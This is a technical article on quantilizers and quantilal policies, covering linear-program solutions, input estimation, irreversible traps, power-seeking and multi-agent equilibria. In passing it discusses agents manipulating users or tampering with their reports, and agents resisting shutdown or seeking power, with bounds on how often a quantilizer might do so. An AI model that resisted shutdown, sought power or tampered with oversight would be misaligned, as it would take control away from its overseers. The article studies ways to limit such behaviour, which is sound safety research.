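The program also limits how much the policy has to randomise. A corner solution has no more positive unknowns than its constraints can determine. So if k states share the maximum ratio, the policy needs at most k − 1 actions beyond one for each visited state. In the example, B and C share the maximum ratio, so the policy needs only one extra action. Even in a large MDP, a quantilal policy may randomise in only a few states.

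### Comparing the two methods

For the MDP with 100 states and 5 actions, the methods compare as follows:

| | Binary search, 20 halvings | Single program |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programs to solve | 10,001 | 1 |
| Unknowns in each | 200 | 501 |
| Constraints in each | 601 | up to 701 |
| Policy | within ε of the best guarantee | exactly quantilal |
| Cost of ten more binary digits | 5,000 more programs | none with exact arithmetic |
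| Effect of rounding | a false rejection can leave a large remainder | an error that one can measure afterwards |

The single program is somewhat larger than each program in the search, but solving it once is far cheaper than solving 10,000 others.

The time needed to solve one linear program also depends on the algorithm. The classic polynomial-time methods are weakly polynomial. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that longer numbers in the input make these methods perform more operations and make each operation slower. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial method on 24 November 2026, settling the open question of whether one exists for every linear program. The number of operations needed for an exact quantilal policy can therefore be polynomial in the numbers of states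 and actions, even if λ has thousands of digits. Binary search benefits less because it must still solve more programs as ε shrinks.

OpenAI's results of the same day also rule out a polynomial running time for any simplex method that moves only between exact corners. The theoretical guarantee for Kosoy's program therefore requires another algorithm. Huiberts expects little effect in practice, since real simplex software doesn't work in this idealised way and the smallest polytope in the proof has an astronomical number of dimensions.

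### Solving the single program reliably

Using exact arithmetic throughout is slow because fractions can grow longer with every operation. According to Gleixner and Steffy, the most successful exact solvers use ordinary rounded arithmetic for most of their calculations. One common approach uses rounded arithmetic to find a candidate corner, recomputes that corner in fractions and uses duality to check that it is optimal. *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking* (2012) applies a similar idea to ordinary MDPs, where a policy identifies a corner of the linear program. In its experiments, the exact calculations did not greatly increase the total running time.

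Rounding the inputs alone can make a solver return the wrong corner of the feasible region. The method in *Combining Precision Boosting with LP Iterative Refinement for Exact Linear Optimization* (2023) therefore reloads the original fractions each time it increases the number of digits. In *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026), Casablanca, Sidaway and colleagues prove that a simplex method that rounds takes the same steps as an exact one, given enough digits and suitable tolerances.

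Kosoy's program is very sensitive to numerical error when the reference rarely visits some state, because the coefficient η/Zσ(s) is then very large. If Zσ(s) is one in a trillion, an error of a billionth in ξ(s) changes the penalty term by 1,000η. Errors matter even more for states that the reference never visits. If rounding gives a share of a billionth to an action that leads to one of them, the resulting policy has no guarantee.

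A designer can prevent this by deleting all such states, and every action that might lead to them, before solving the program. Each remaining state keeps at least one action, because the actions the reference policy takes there lead only to states it visits.

An approximate solution may be good enough if its error is known. Casablanca and colleagues let their solver stop once exactly checked upper and lower limits on the optimum differ by no more than a chosen amount. In Kosoy's game, a policy gives a lower limit and a penalty gives an upper one. For example, the policy that chooses b with probability 0.832 and c with probability 0.168 guarantees 1.656. A penalty of 5 on B and 15 on C, which uses the whole budget, leaves B worth 3.5 and C worth 2.5, so no policy can earn more than half of 3.5, or 1.75. This proves, without any test of equality, that the policy is within 0.094 of the best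 possible guarantee.

### What the search is still useful for

The search remains useful for questions about a single action. Suppose a designer wants an agent to ask for human approval as often as it can without lowering its guarantee. Solving Kosoy's program once gives one quantilal policy, which may ask less often than another that is equally good. Searching over the floor on the probability of asking finds the highest value that doesn't lower the guarantee, and 20 halvings require only 20 linear programs after the one for QV.

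The search also needs only the guaranteed value under a given set of floors as input, not a policy, a penalty or a dual solution. It could therefore recover a near-optimal policy in any one-controller problem where we can compute those values exactly, even if we don't know a linear program for the policy itself.

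## Choosing and estimating the inputs

Exact arithmetic removes calculation errors, but errors in the inputs can still make the result wrong. Kosoy's program needs the penalty weight η, the reference's visit shares and the transition probabilities, and a designer often has to estimate all three.

### The penalty weight

Kosoy suggests setting η to the average amount by which the stated reward overrates the states that the reference visits:

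η = Σ Zσ(s) × max(R(s) − R*(s), 0),

where R*(s) is the true reward. States that the stated reward underrates count as zero, so they can't offset the others. This is the smallest η that meets the earlier condition for QV to be a lower bound on the true reward of a quantilal policy.

Suppose the average overrating is really e. A policy with maximum ratio M can then lose as much as e × M, whatever η the designer chose, so if η is below e, QV overstates the guarantee by (e − η) × M. A low η also favours policies with a high M, which widens the gap. In the worked example, with rewards of 2, 6 and 10 for the three destinations, the results for e = 0.5 are:

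| η used | Policy chosen (a, b, c) | QV computed | Actual guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0, 0, 1 | 4.00 | −5.00 |
| 0.2 | 0, 5/6, 1/6 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 0, 5/6, 1/6 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.20 |

Here the same policy is quantilal for every η between 0.1 and 0.7, so underestimating η within that range only makes QV too optimistic. But a designer who uses 0.09 instead of 0.11 gets the policy that always chooses c, which lowers the actual guarantee from 1.67 to −5.

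Setting η too high is safer than setting it too low. The chosen policy is at least as good as the reference when the penalty per unit of maximum ratio is η. Lowering the penalty to its true value, e, helps the chosen policy at least as much as it helps the reference, because the reference's maximum ratio is 1, the lowest possible. An overestimate can therefore miss a chance to improve on imitation, but it can't make the guarantee worse than imitation's.

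One way to estimate η is to sample states in proportion to how often the reference policy visits them and have people judge how far the stated reward overrates each one. If no state's overrating can exceed 10, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a margin to add to the sample average. At 95% confidence, the margin is 0.39 after 1,000 independent checks and 0.12 after 10,000. Without a known limit on the overrating, no number of checks gives a margin. For example, a single state with a visit share of 0.001 and an overrating of 500 could account for an entire average of 0.5, yet 1,000 checks would miss it more than a third of the time.

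*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a quantilizing agent whose threshold the designer must supply. It leaves open when the agent could adapt that threshold as it interacts with its environment. Kosoy later sketched a protocol that takes the necessary number from the user's forecasts. The user regularly reports how likely they are to succeed or fail by each future date if they continue alone. Manipulating the user or tampering with the report counts as failure, so the reported chance of failing soon is an upper limit on the chance that the user's own behaviour soon leads to such tampering. If the reported chance is 0.1% for the next day, an agent that quantilizes over the day at q = 0.1 causes tampering with probability at most 1%. The agent can choose q so that the expected improvement outweighs this risk, then repeat the process the next day with a new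 forecast.

The short horizon matters because people usually want help with hard tasks, which they may well expect to fail at eventually but seldom expect to fail at today. The protocol depends on accurate forecasts. A critic objected that in chess, people may misjudge many of the moves that look good to both them and a strong engine. Kosoy replied that the agent aims only at the user's evaluation at the end of each short period, not at a distant goal of its own. The agent would then play better chess than the user but worse chess than an unconstrained engine.

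### Estimating the reference from records

A designer who knows both σ and the transition probabilities can compute the visit shares exactly. Otherwise, the designer has to estimate them from records of the trusted behaviour. The designer can draw one independent sample by running the reference, stopping it with probability 1 − λ at each step, and recording the state where it stopped. With λ = 0.99, each sample takes about 100 steps, so 1,000 samples take about 100,000 steps.

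A state with a visit share of 0.001 is absent from 1,000 such samples with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Its estimated share is then zero, so the program forbids the state and every action that might lead to it. For example, if crossing a bridge carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmless delay and the records contain no such delay, the agent may never use the bridge. If no policy can avoid the missing state, perhaps because the process sometimes starts in it, the program has no solution. It takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a state with a share of 0.001 at least once.

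Overestimates are more dangerous. Suppose a designer draws 200 samples in the worked example. C has a true share of 0.025, so it should appear five times. By chance it appears at least ten times in 3% of such draws, and at most once in 4%. If A's count makes up the difference and η is 0.5, the calculation gives:

| Appearances of C | Estimated share | Policy chosen (a, b, c) | QV computed | Actual guarantee |
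|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0, 0.96, 0.04 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0, 0.83, 0.17 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0, 0.71, 0.29 | 2.14 | 0.71 |

With one appearance, the policy is too cautious about C but guarantees the computed value. With ten appearances, the designer expects at least 2.14 but can rely on only 0.71, less than the 1.20 from imitating the reference.

The remedy is to enter a cautious lower limit for each share instead of the best estimate. If every entry is at most the true share, the computed ratios are at least the true ones and QV is a valid guarantee. The entries don't have to add up to 1, because the program uses them only to set the cost of visiting each state. With little data, the lower limits can be far below the true shares. If C appears five times in 200 samples, the lower limit at 95% confidence is about 0.01, so the program would treat C as two and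 a half times as rare as it is.

Adding an imaginary observation of every possibility, as statisticians often do to avoid zero estimates, would be a mistake here. One imaginary visit added to 1,000 real ones gives an unobserved state a share of about 0.001, so a policy with a maximum ratio of 10 could be in that state 1% of the time. If the reference never actually enters the state, there is no limit on the potential harm.

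A designer who knows the transition probabilities can instead estimate the reference's action probabilities and calculate the visit shares from them. This helps with states too rare to appear in the records. In the example of six doors, if the person behaves the same way at each door, a few hundred observations of single doors are enough for a rough estimate of the one-in-a-million chance of reaching the last room. But errors multiply from door to door. If the chance of opening each door is estimated as 0.12 when it is 0.10, the estimated chance of reaching the last room is about three times the true one.

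*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) argues that an agent in the real world will probably never meet exactly the same state twice. If so, counting fails, because almost every new state would have an estimated share of zero. Grouping similar states makes counting workable but weakens the guarantee, since a policy can keep its visits to a group within the limit while concentrating them on the group's worst state.

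### Unknown models and irreversible states

When the transition probabilities are unknown too, the agent has to learn what its actions do, and some mistakes may be permanent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two environments. In the first, one action earns a reward of 1 per step and another leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever; in the second, the two actions are swapped. The agent can't tell the environments apart until it has acted, so every learning method does badly in at least one of them. Researchers call such an irreversible bad state a trap. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes the right behaviour in environments that may contain traps as a big open question.

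The 2018 work on quantilal policies ended with a plan for this problem. If the reference policy rarely falls into traps, limiting how far the agent departs from it also limits how often the agent falls into them. Kosoy intended to combine this idea with learning from an advisor. The agent would learn the advisor's behaviour as it acted and use that behaviour as the reference policy. The advisor could then make an occasional fatal mistake, but the agent's results would approach a quantilized value instead of the optimal one, and the bound on its losses would include a term proportional to the advisor's rate of falling into traps.

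The 2019 paper is the source of the method for learning from an advisor, but not of the quantilization. In that method, the agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It repeatedly samples a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a stretch of time. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would take that action with positive probability under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. If not, it lets the advisor choose the action and learns from what happens.

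Kosoy measures success by regret, the best policy's expected reward minus the agent's. As λ approaches 1, the regret bound shrinks in proportion to (1 − λ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly in proportion to (1 − λ)^(−1/4). Raising λ from 0.9999 to 0.99999999 makes the agent's horizon 10,000 times as long and reduces the regret bound tenfold, but requires only about ten times as many delegations.

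The theorem still requires the condition that the plan was meant to remove, which is that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value and takes an optimal action with at least some minimum probability in every state. In practice, this differs greatly from quantilization. Suppose a human operator presses a fatal button once in 10,000 shifts. The safety check treats any action the advisor might take as safe, so the agent could press the button whenever a mistaken hypothesis recommended it. A quantilized policy with a maximum ratio of 10 would limit the resulting state to ten times its share under the operator. *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* still lists traps as an open subproblem. One proposed approach starts from actions known to be safe and gradually discovers more, but with a rich set of hypotheses that discovery can be approximate at best.

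Plaut and colleagues remove the restriction to finitely many states. Their agent starts with no knowledge of the environment and may ask a mentor what to do. It applies what it learns in one state to similar states, less reliably the more the states differ. Under standard assumptions from learning theory, both its average regret and its rate of asking for help fall towards zero. They measure regret against the mentor's performance, whereas Kosoy's agent can approach the optimal reward even with a mediocre advisor. Learning can also be very slow. If describing a state takes n dimensions, the bound on total regret over T steps is proportional to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten dimensions, halving the bound on average regret takes about four million times as many steps.

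An agent without a mentor has fewer options. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025), the agent can either do nothing, for a reward of 0, or follow a baseline policy that works in familiar situations but may cause unbounded losses elsewhere. Caution can help if some situations resemble familiar ones. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent cannot explore safely, and no method achieves low regret.

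*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) points out that a person may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the sequence is so complicated that the person would never carry it out. A mentor who only watches and intervenes may therefore miss such a sequence, but a limit relative to the mentor's behaviour can rule it out without anyone having to recognise it.

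### Where a trusted distribution comes from

Human behaviour is the usual candidate for the reference, but an accurate model of a person may leave a quantilizer little room to deviate from it. If the model predicts one action with probability 0.999, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 must still take that action at least 99% of the time, because it can raise the combined probability of the alternatives at most tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01. A less accurate model would spread probability over more actions, but the extra options would reflect the model's errors rather than human judgement.

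People may overlook many reasonable plans simply because the plans didn't occur to them. A designer could therefore vary incidental conditions in the model, such as the order of the options or the words the person has just read, and use the resulting range of predicted actions as the reference. This can distort the predictions when a condition matters to the decision. For example, making the room slightly colder affects whether the person should wear a jacket. The guarantee would also be relative to the varied predictions, and nobody has observed their average hidden cost.

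Another suggestion is to build the distribution without a model of people by giving less probability to actions with a larger measured impact on the world. The guarantee then depends on how well the impact measure tracks harm. A designer who trusts the measure could instead subtract it directly from the reward.

### Quantilizers and bits of output

A further objection is that quantilizing achieves little more than limiting the length of an optimiser's output. In a long list of strategies drawn at random from the reference distribution, about a fraction q belong to the top q, so one of these usually appears within the first few multiples of 1/q entries. Its position takes about log₂(1/q) bits to write down, so an optimiser that may output that many bits, plus a constant, can do at least as well by the stated utility. Conversely, if the distribution favours strategies with short descriptions,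 the best n-bit strategy has a probability of roughly 2^(−n), and a quantilizer with q slightly below that does at least as well. On this view, q = 0.1 corresponds to about 3.3 bits and q = 1/1,000,000 to about 20, and doubts about whether short outputs make a powerful optimiser safe apply equally to quantilizers.

However, the comparison concerns the stated utility, while quantilization is meant to limit hidden costs. In the introductory example, two bits are enough to name any of the text generator's three outputs, so an optimiser restricted to two bits always produces the third output, which has a true quality of 0.4. The corresponding quantilizer, with q = 1/4, produces that output only 8% of the time and has an average quality of 0.86. The equivalence also holds only if the reference favours short descriptions, which human behaviour may not do.

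The objection does show that protection weakens quickly as q shrinks. With q = 2^(−100), the guarantee allows hidden costs to grow by a factor of about 10³⁰, and a strategy such as typing a short program that builds an optimiser may be likely enough under the reference to make up most of the top fraction. For a quantilal policy, the corresponding number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the maximum ratio.

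### Power-seeking

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that many decision-making procedures, including quantilizers, favour actions that keep options open. Their opening example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man in which the player either dies at once or survives and reaches a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A maximiser survives in four of them, because survival leads to two outcomes and death to only one. More generally, if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many orderings favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

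For quantilizers, the proof assumes that the reference gives every available option the same probability. Such a reference already favours the larger set, since drawing one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random leads to survival two thirds of the time. A reference based on trusted behaviour may favour the smaller set. Suppose an agent can accept being switched off or resist in either of two ways, and the reference resists once in 1,000 decisions. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then resists at most once in 100, whatever its utility function. Turner and Tadepalli's broader theorem, for decisions that depend only on the options' expected utilities, doesn't cover this case either, because the quantilizer's choice also depends on the reference probabilities.

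The strength of this protection depends on the reference. People regularly seek money, allies and influence, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can do so up to ten times as often as they do. In an MDP, the state description must also record the relevant kind of power, just as it must record delegation to maximisers.

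## Several separately controlled agents

No published algorithm appears to compute quantilal policies for several separately controlled agents. Kosoy's algorithms are for a single controller, and the closest work on Markov games uses different penalties or different assumptions about hidden errors. The results below without a cited source are derived from Kosoy's definitions and are not published theorems.

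### A team under one planner

A planner that controls a whole team can treat each combination of the agents' actions as a single joint action. The problem is then an ordinary MDP with the team's trusted behaviour as the reference policy, so Kosoy's exact linear program applies without change. It returns a probability for each joint action in each state.

The program has one unknown for each pair of state and joint action, so its size grows exponentially with the number of agents. With 100 states and four actions per agent, the sizes are:

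| Agents | Joint actions per state | Unknowns in the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 401 |
| 2 | 16 | 1,601 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 102,401 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 104,857,601 |

The number of states often grows too. Five robots that can each be in 20 places have 3.2 million joint positions.

The program can be much smaller if the next state depends only on how many agents take each action, because the planner can then merge all joint actions with the same counts. Five agents with four actions each give 56 cases per state instead of 1,024, and ten agents give 286 instead of more than a million.

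Apart from the requirement that shares are non-negative, the program has about 200 constraints regardless of team size, so some quantilal policy uses at most 199 joint actions across all 100 states. A solver can start with a few joint actions and use the dual values to add only those that would raise the guarantee. This saves time if the solver can find the best joint action without listing them all.

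### What shared randomness is worth

The planner's policy may require agents to randomise together. Suppose two agents each choose L or R once, and the pair of choices is the resulting state. Matching pays 1 and a mismatch pays 0. The reference plays (L,L) or (R,R) with probability 1/2 each. The agents have these options:

| How the agents choose | Probability of (L,L) | Probability of (R,R) | Probability of a mismatch | Maximum ratio | Guarantee |
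|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 − η |
| Both always L | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 − 2η |
| Two separate coins | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | unlimited | none |

Without a shared signal, any randomisation by either agent risks a mismatch, which the reference never produces. The agents must therefore either both always choose L or both always choose R, and the best they can guarantee is 1 − 2η.

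The visit distributions that separate agents can produce therefore don't form a convex set. The agents can both always choose L or both always choose R, but they can't produce an equal mixture of the two resulting visit distributions. If each agent averages its own two policies instead, the agents randomize independently and sometimes choose different actions. In *Convex Markov Games*, Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2024) show the same effect in a game with two players, two states and two actions, where the midpoint between two achievable joint distributions is not achievable.

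A linear program can't describe such a set, because linear constraints always define a convex one. In the example, independent choice requires

Pr(L,L) × Pr(R,R) = Pr(L,R) × Pr(R,L),

which multiplies unknowns by each other.

The minimax exchange fails for the same reason, so the order of play now matters. If the agents commit first and always play L, the adversary puts a penalty of 2 on (L,L) and the agents lose 2η. If the adversary commits first, the agents can go wherever the penalty is lower, so the adversary's best choice is a penalty of 1 on each matching outcome, and the agents lose only η.

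This argument extends to any MDP in which every agent sees the full state. Once the penalty is fixed, some deterministic joint policy is optimal, and separate agents can carry it out by each looking up their own action. So when the adversary moves first, the value is always the planner's QV. Kosoy's value program gives an upper bound on what separate agents can guarantee, and the gap between that bound and their best guarantee without shared randomness is the amount that shared randomness would add.

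Separate agents may also need memory. Suppose two agents see either sun or rain, with equal probability, before they reach the state where they choose, and that state doesn't record the weather. If both remember it, they can play L after sun and R after rain, which works as well as a shared coin. If they respond only to the current state, they again get 1 − 2η. A single controller can average its choices over histories without changing any visit share. Separate agents generally can't, because averaging several joint choices, each made independently, usually gives one that the agents can't make independently.

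A natural way to search for good separate policies is to improve one agent at a time. With the other agents' policies fixed, each agent faces an ordinary MDP, and the exact linear program finds its best reply. The team's guarantee never falls during this process, but the search can stop before reaching the best policies. Suppose matching on R gave a reward of 3 instead of 1. Two agents that start with L would stay there, because whichever switched first would risk a mismatch. Their guarantee would be 1 − 2η, although both playing R would guarantee 3 − 2η.

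### How limits combine across agents

A designer may prefer to give each agent its own quantilizer. Suppose two agents act once, their references are independent, and each reference takes a rare action with probability 0.01. If both agents quantilize at q = 0.1, each takes its rare action with probability at most 0.1. A harm that requires both rare actions can therefore become 100 times as likely, rising from once in 10,000 decisions to once in 100.

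Harm that adds up across agents grows much less. If the total harm is the sum of one term for the first agent's action and another for the second's, each term can grow at most tenfold, and so can the total. More generally, if each term depends on at most k agents, the total grows by a factor of at most (1/q)ᵏ, however many agents there are.

When a harm may depend on all n agents, a joint limit of 10 requires qⁿ = 0.1:

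| Agents | q for each agent | Maximum ratio for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 3.16 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

The agents don't have to share the limit equally. With two agents, one can have a maximum ratio of 5 and the other 2, which is useful if the first has much more to gain from departing from its reference. In a team of ten where no harm involves more than two agents, each can use q = 0.32 instead of 0.79.

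These figures depend on the agents' references being independent. In the matching example, each agent's own reference is a fair coin flip. Two agents that imitate their references exactly, with q = 1, still mismatch half the time, although the reference pair always matches. Drivers at a crossing avoid this problem because a traffic light coordinates them. A model of their behaviour has to include the light in the state, or the drivers will appear to stop and go at random.

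Limits on each agent's visits to its own locations don't solve the problem either, because they don't account for timing. Suppose two trains share a stretch of single track. Under the reference, the first train is on it only at step 1 and the second only at step 2. If the second train arrives one step early, its discounted share of time on the track rises only by a factor of 1/λ, or about 1.01 for λ = 0.99. But both trains are then on the track at once, which never happens under the reference. A limit on visits to joint states prevents this.

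Limits on action probabilities multiply across both agents and time steps. If each of five agents makes one action 10% more likely at each of ten steps, the run in which all five take that action at every step becomes 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely.

### Agents with different rewards

When each agent has its own reward, there is no single guarantee to maximise. A natural definition gives agent i a reward Rᵢ and a penalty weight ηᵢ, and sets

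guarantee of agent i = Σ Zπ(s) × Rᵢ(s) − ηᵢ × (largest ratio of Zπ(s) to Zσ(s)),

where all the agents' policies together produce Zπ, and Zσ comes from the trusted behaviour of the whole group. The policies are *mutually quantilal* if no agent can raise its own guarantee by changing only its own policy. This is a Nash equilibrium among quantilal agents. Anyone can check a proposed equilibrium in polynomial time by solving one linear program per agent, with the others' policies fixed.

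The theory of convex Markov games implies that such equilibria exist if the reference visits every state. Gemp and colleagues define these games as those in which each player's utility is a continuous function of the visit distributions and is concave in the player's own distribution. The guarantee above fits this definition because it is a linear function minus a maximum of linear functions, and therefore concave, and it is continuous as long as every Zσ(s) is positive. Their existence theorem then gives an equilibrium in which each agent uses one stationary, possibly randomized, policy.

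The usual argument for Markov games is not enough to prove this. The standard fixed-point theorem requires an agent's best replies to form a convex set, which they do when described by visit shares but not when described by action probabilities. Gemp and colleagues use a more general theorem, which only requires that one can shrink each set of best replies continuously to a point.

If the reference never visits some states, the guarantee can jump to minus infinity and the theorem doesn't apply. A single controller can delete every action that might lead to such a state. Several agents may have no such actions to delete, as in the matching example, where neither L nor R is dangerous by itself. When all agents share the same reward and penalty weight, the best choice of separate policies is an equilibrium, so one still exists. No published theorem seems to cover agents with different rewards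 when the reference leaves some states unvisited.

Existence also says little about quality. Suppose the reference in the matching example makes occasional mistakes, so that it produces each matching outcome with probability 0.499 and each mismatch with probability 0.001. With η = 0.1, there are at least three equilibria:

| Policies | Stated reward | Maximum ratio | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
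| Both always L | 1 | 2.004 | 0.80 |
| Both always R | 1 | 2.004 | 0.80 |
| Two separate coins | 0.5 | 250 | −24.5 |
| Reference, for comparison | 0.998 | 1 | 0.90 |

Two separate coins form an equilibrium because neither agent can reduce mismatches on its own. If one agent plays L more often, the two match as often as before, but one kind of mismatch becomes more common, which raises the maximum ratio. A common way to rule out implausible equilibria is to require a minimum probability for every action, but that doesn't help here because both agents already use both actions.

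Unlike a single quantilal controller, mutually quantilal agents can end up with a lower guarantee than the reference behaviour. One agent can return to its part of the reference behaviour, but it can't make the others return or restore the coordination between them.

One could instead compare each agent's current policy with its reference policy while holding the other agents' current policies fixed. Imitation would then always have a ratio of 1. But in the example, two separate coins would have a guarantee of 0.5 − η, or 0.4, even though the agents mismatch 250 times as often as the trusted pair. This is because each agent's baseline would already include the other's departure from the reference.

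### Finding an equilibrium

Computing a Nash equilibrium of a Markov game is PPAD-hard, which means a polynomial-time method would also solve a large class of fixed-point problems that researchers believe have no such method. As Gemp and colleagues note, convex Markov games include ordinary ones, so they are at least as hard. Small penalty weights don't make the quantilal version easier. If the reference's smallest visit share is z, the weighted penalty lies between η and η/z, so for tiny η a mutually quantilal equilibrium is almost an equilibrium of the ordinary game.

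Gemp and colleagues approximate equilibria by minimising an upper limit on exploitability, which is the most any player could gain by changing its policy. They smooth the problem by adding a bonus for varied behaviour, and gradually reduce the bonus. The method requires known transition probabilities and has no guarantee of convergence, but most experiments took about a minute on one processor.

One experiment uses a penalty that, like the maximum ratio, has a kink. Two warehouse robots earn reward by delivering packages, and moving fast is dangerous when both are at the pickup point. Each robot is penalized if it spends more than 10% of its discounted time moving fast in that situation. The robots chose the fast action there 69% of the time without the penalty and 42% of the time with it. The designer wrote the penalty as a fixed rule, so it didn't protect the robots against dangers the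 designer hadn't thought of.

Stronger results exist for agents with a common goal. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) proves that if the utilities are differentiable and every policy visits every state, a set of policies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no agent can improve its utility by a small change to its own policy. All agents can then update at the same time, each following the gradient of its own utility. When they share a utility, the average distance from equilibrium falls below ε after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². The bound depends on the sum of the agents' action counts rather than the number of joint actions. For five agents with four actions each, the sum is 20 and the number of joint actions is 1,024.

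When agents must learn from experience, halving ε takes about 16 times as many samples if they have a simulator that can start from any state, and about 32 times as many if they can only record their own runs.

The maximum ratio isn't differentiable where two states tie, and quantilal policies often sit exactly at such ties. In the one-controller example with destinations A, B and C, the best policy gave B and C the same ratio. One can get around this by replacing the maximum with

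(1/k) × ln Σ exp(k × Zπ(s)/Zσ(s)),

which is smooth and exceeds the maximum ratio by at most ln(number of states)/k. For 100 states and k = 100, the difference is at most 0.046. The slope of this expression also has a simple meaning. It is a penalty that uses the adversary's whole budget and falls mostly on the states with the highest ratios, so each gradient step is a reply to a slightly softened adversary.

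With this change, the method of Barakat and colleagues applies to a team of quantilal agents with a common reward, if the reference visits every state. The agents don't have to exchange anything while learning, since each can estimate the visit shares of states from its own records. Rare states make the method slow, because the bound on the number of steps can grow with k/z², where z is the smallest reference share.

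The method may also reach a bad equilibrium. If both agents in the matching example start by choosing their actions with separate coin tosses, gradient updates leave their policies unchanged, and the guarantee stays at about −24.5. This happens when each agent starts from its own part of the reference, even though that choice seems cautious.

*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) provides convergent methods in which two players with opposed utilities take turns. Two quantilal players don't fit this model, even if their rewards sum to zero. Each player's guarantee is reduced by that player's η times the same maximum ratio M, so the guarantees add up to −(η₁ + η₂) × M instead of zero, and both players gain when M falls.

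### Markov games with uncertain rewards

Kosoy's formula turns an unknown penalty into a known deduction from the reward. *Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) gives a similar result for robust Markov games, in which several players each prepare for the worst rewards and transition probabilities within some set of possibilities. It proves that finding an equilibrium of such a game is equivalent to finding one in a regularised game, where each player's payoff includes a term that depends on the policies.

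The equivalence requires that the adversary's options in one state don't depend on what it does in another. Kosoy's adversary has one budget for all states, so the theorem doesn't cover quantilal agents in general, though it does apply to a single decision, where there is only one state.

McMahan and colleagues also show that finding a robust equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game with a single decision is PPAD-hard when only the rewards are uncertain, whereas a linear program solves the ordinary version of the game. Each player prepares for its own worst case, so the payoffs that the players act on no longer add up to zero. The problem can be solved in polynomial time for a class of games in which the uncertainty splits into a separate part for each player.

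For quantilal rivals making one decision, the split corresponds to harm that adds up across agents. If each agent's action causes its own hidden harm with its own budget, agent 1's payoff falls by η(M₁ + M₂), where M₁ and M₂ are the maximum ratios of the two agents' action probabilities to their reference probabilities. Agent 1 can't affect M₂, so replacing −ηM₂ with +ηM₂ leaves its best replies unchanged. With the matching change for agent 2, the payoffs sum to zero and one linear program finds an equilibrium. If harm depends on both actions together and the references are independent, the deduction is ηM₁M₂, and this replacement no longer works.

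For example, suppose a goalkeeper and a striker each choose left or right, and the goalkeeper saves the shot if the choices match. The goalkeeper's reference policy dives left 80% of the time, the striker's shoots left half the time, and η is 0.1 for both. Without penalties, both would choose left half the time. In the quantilal equilibrium, the goalkeeper dives left 60% of the time, the striker shoots left 25% of the time, and the goalkeeper saves 45% of shots. The pull toward its reference policy makes the goalkeeper more predictable, and the striker exploits this by shooting right more often. If the goalkeeper just imitated its reference policy, the striker would always shoot right and the goalkeeper would save only 20% of shots.

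### An average penalty or a cap

KL penalties are easier to use in games because, if the agents act independently under both their policies and their reference policies, the KL divergence of the joint policy is the sum of the individual divergences. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts each player's KL penalty from its own payoff and adds it to the opponent's, so the game remains zero-sum. The regularised equilibrium in each state is then unique.

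Chen and colleagues study players that learn from a fixed set of recorded games. Earlier methods subtract a margin from the estimated value of actions that appear rarely in the data. Chen and colleagues prove that a KL penalty towards a fixed reference is enough without this margin. Their error bound falls in proportion to 1/n for n recorded games, compared with 1/√n for earlier methods. The error is relative to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty, and the result assumes that the records cover what happens when either player alone changes its policy.

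Against a fixed opponent, the best reply has the same form as for one controller, with probabilities proportional to the reference probability times exp(value/κ). Chen and colleagues write η for the inverse of the penalty weight κ, so their η has the opposite effect to Kosoy's. They describe the reference as a barrier that keeps the probability of unsupported actions negligible whatever their estimated value. This holds exactly for actions that the reference never takes, but a rare action can become common if its stated value is high enough. Suppose the reference takes one action with probability 0.001 and otherwise takes another with a value of 0. With κ = 1, the results are:

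| Stated value of the rare action | Probability with the KL penalty | Ratio to the reference | Highest probability with a cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 | 7.3 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.129 | 129 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.957 | 957 | 0.01 |

A cap on the ratio keeps the probability at or below 0.01, no matter how high the stated value is. With the KL penalty, the limit depends on the range of possible values, and a hidden error in the reward can make a value high.

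The two measures can also rank policies differently by how close they are to the reference. If the reference chooses between two actions with equal probability, an agent that always takes the first has a maximum ratio of 2 and a KL divergence of 0.69. An agent that raises the probability of a one-in-a-million action to 0.01, and otherwise acts like the reference, has a maximum ratio of 10,000 but a divergence of only 0.08, because an action that remains fairly rare contributes little to the KL average.

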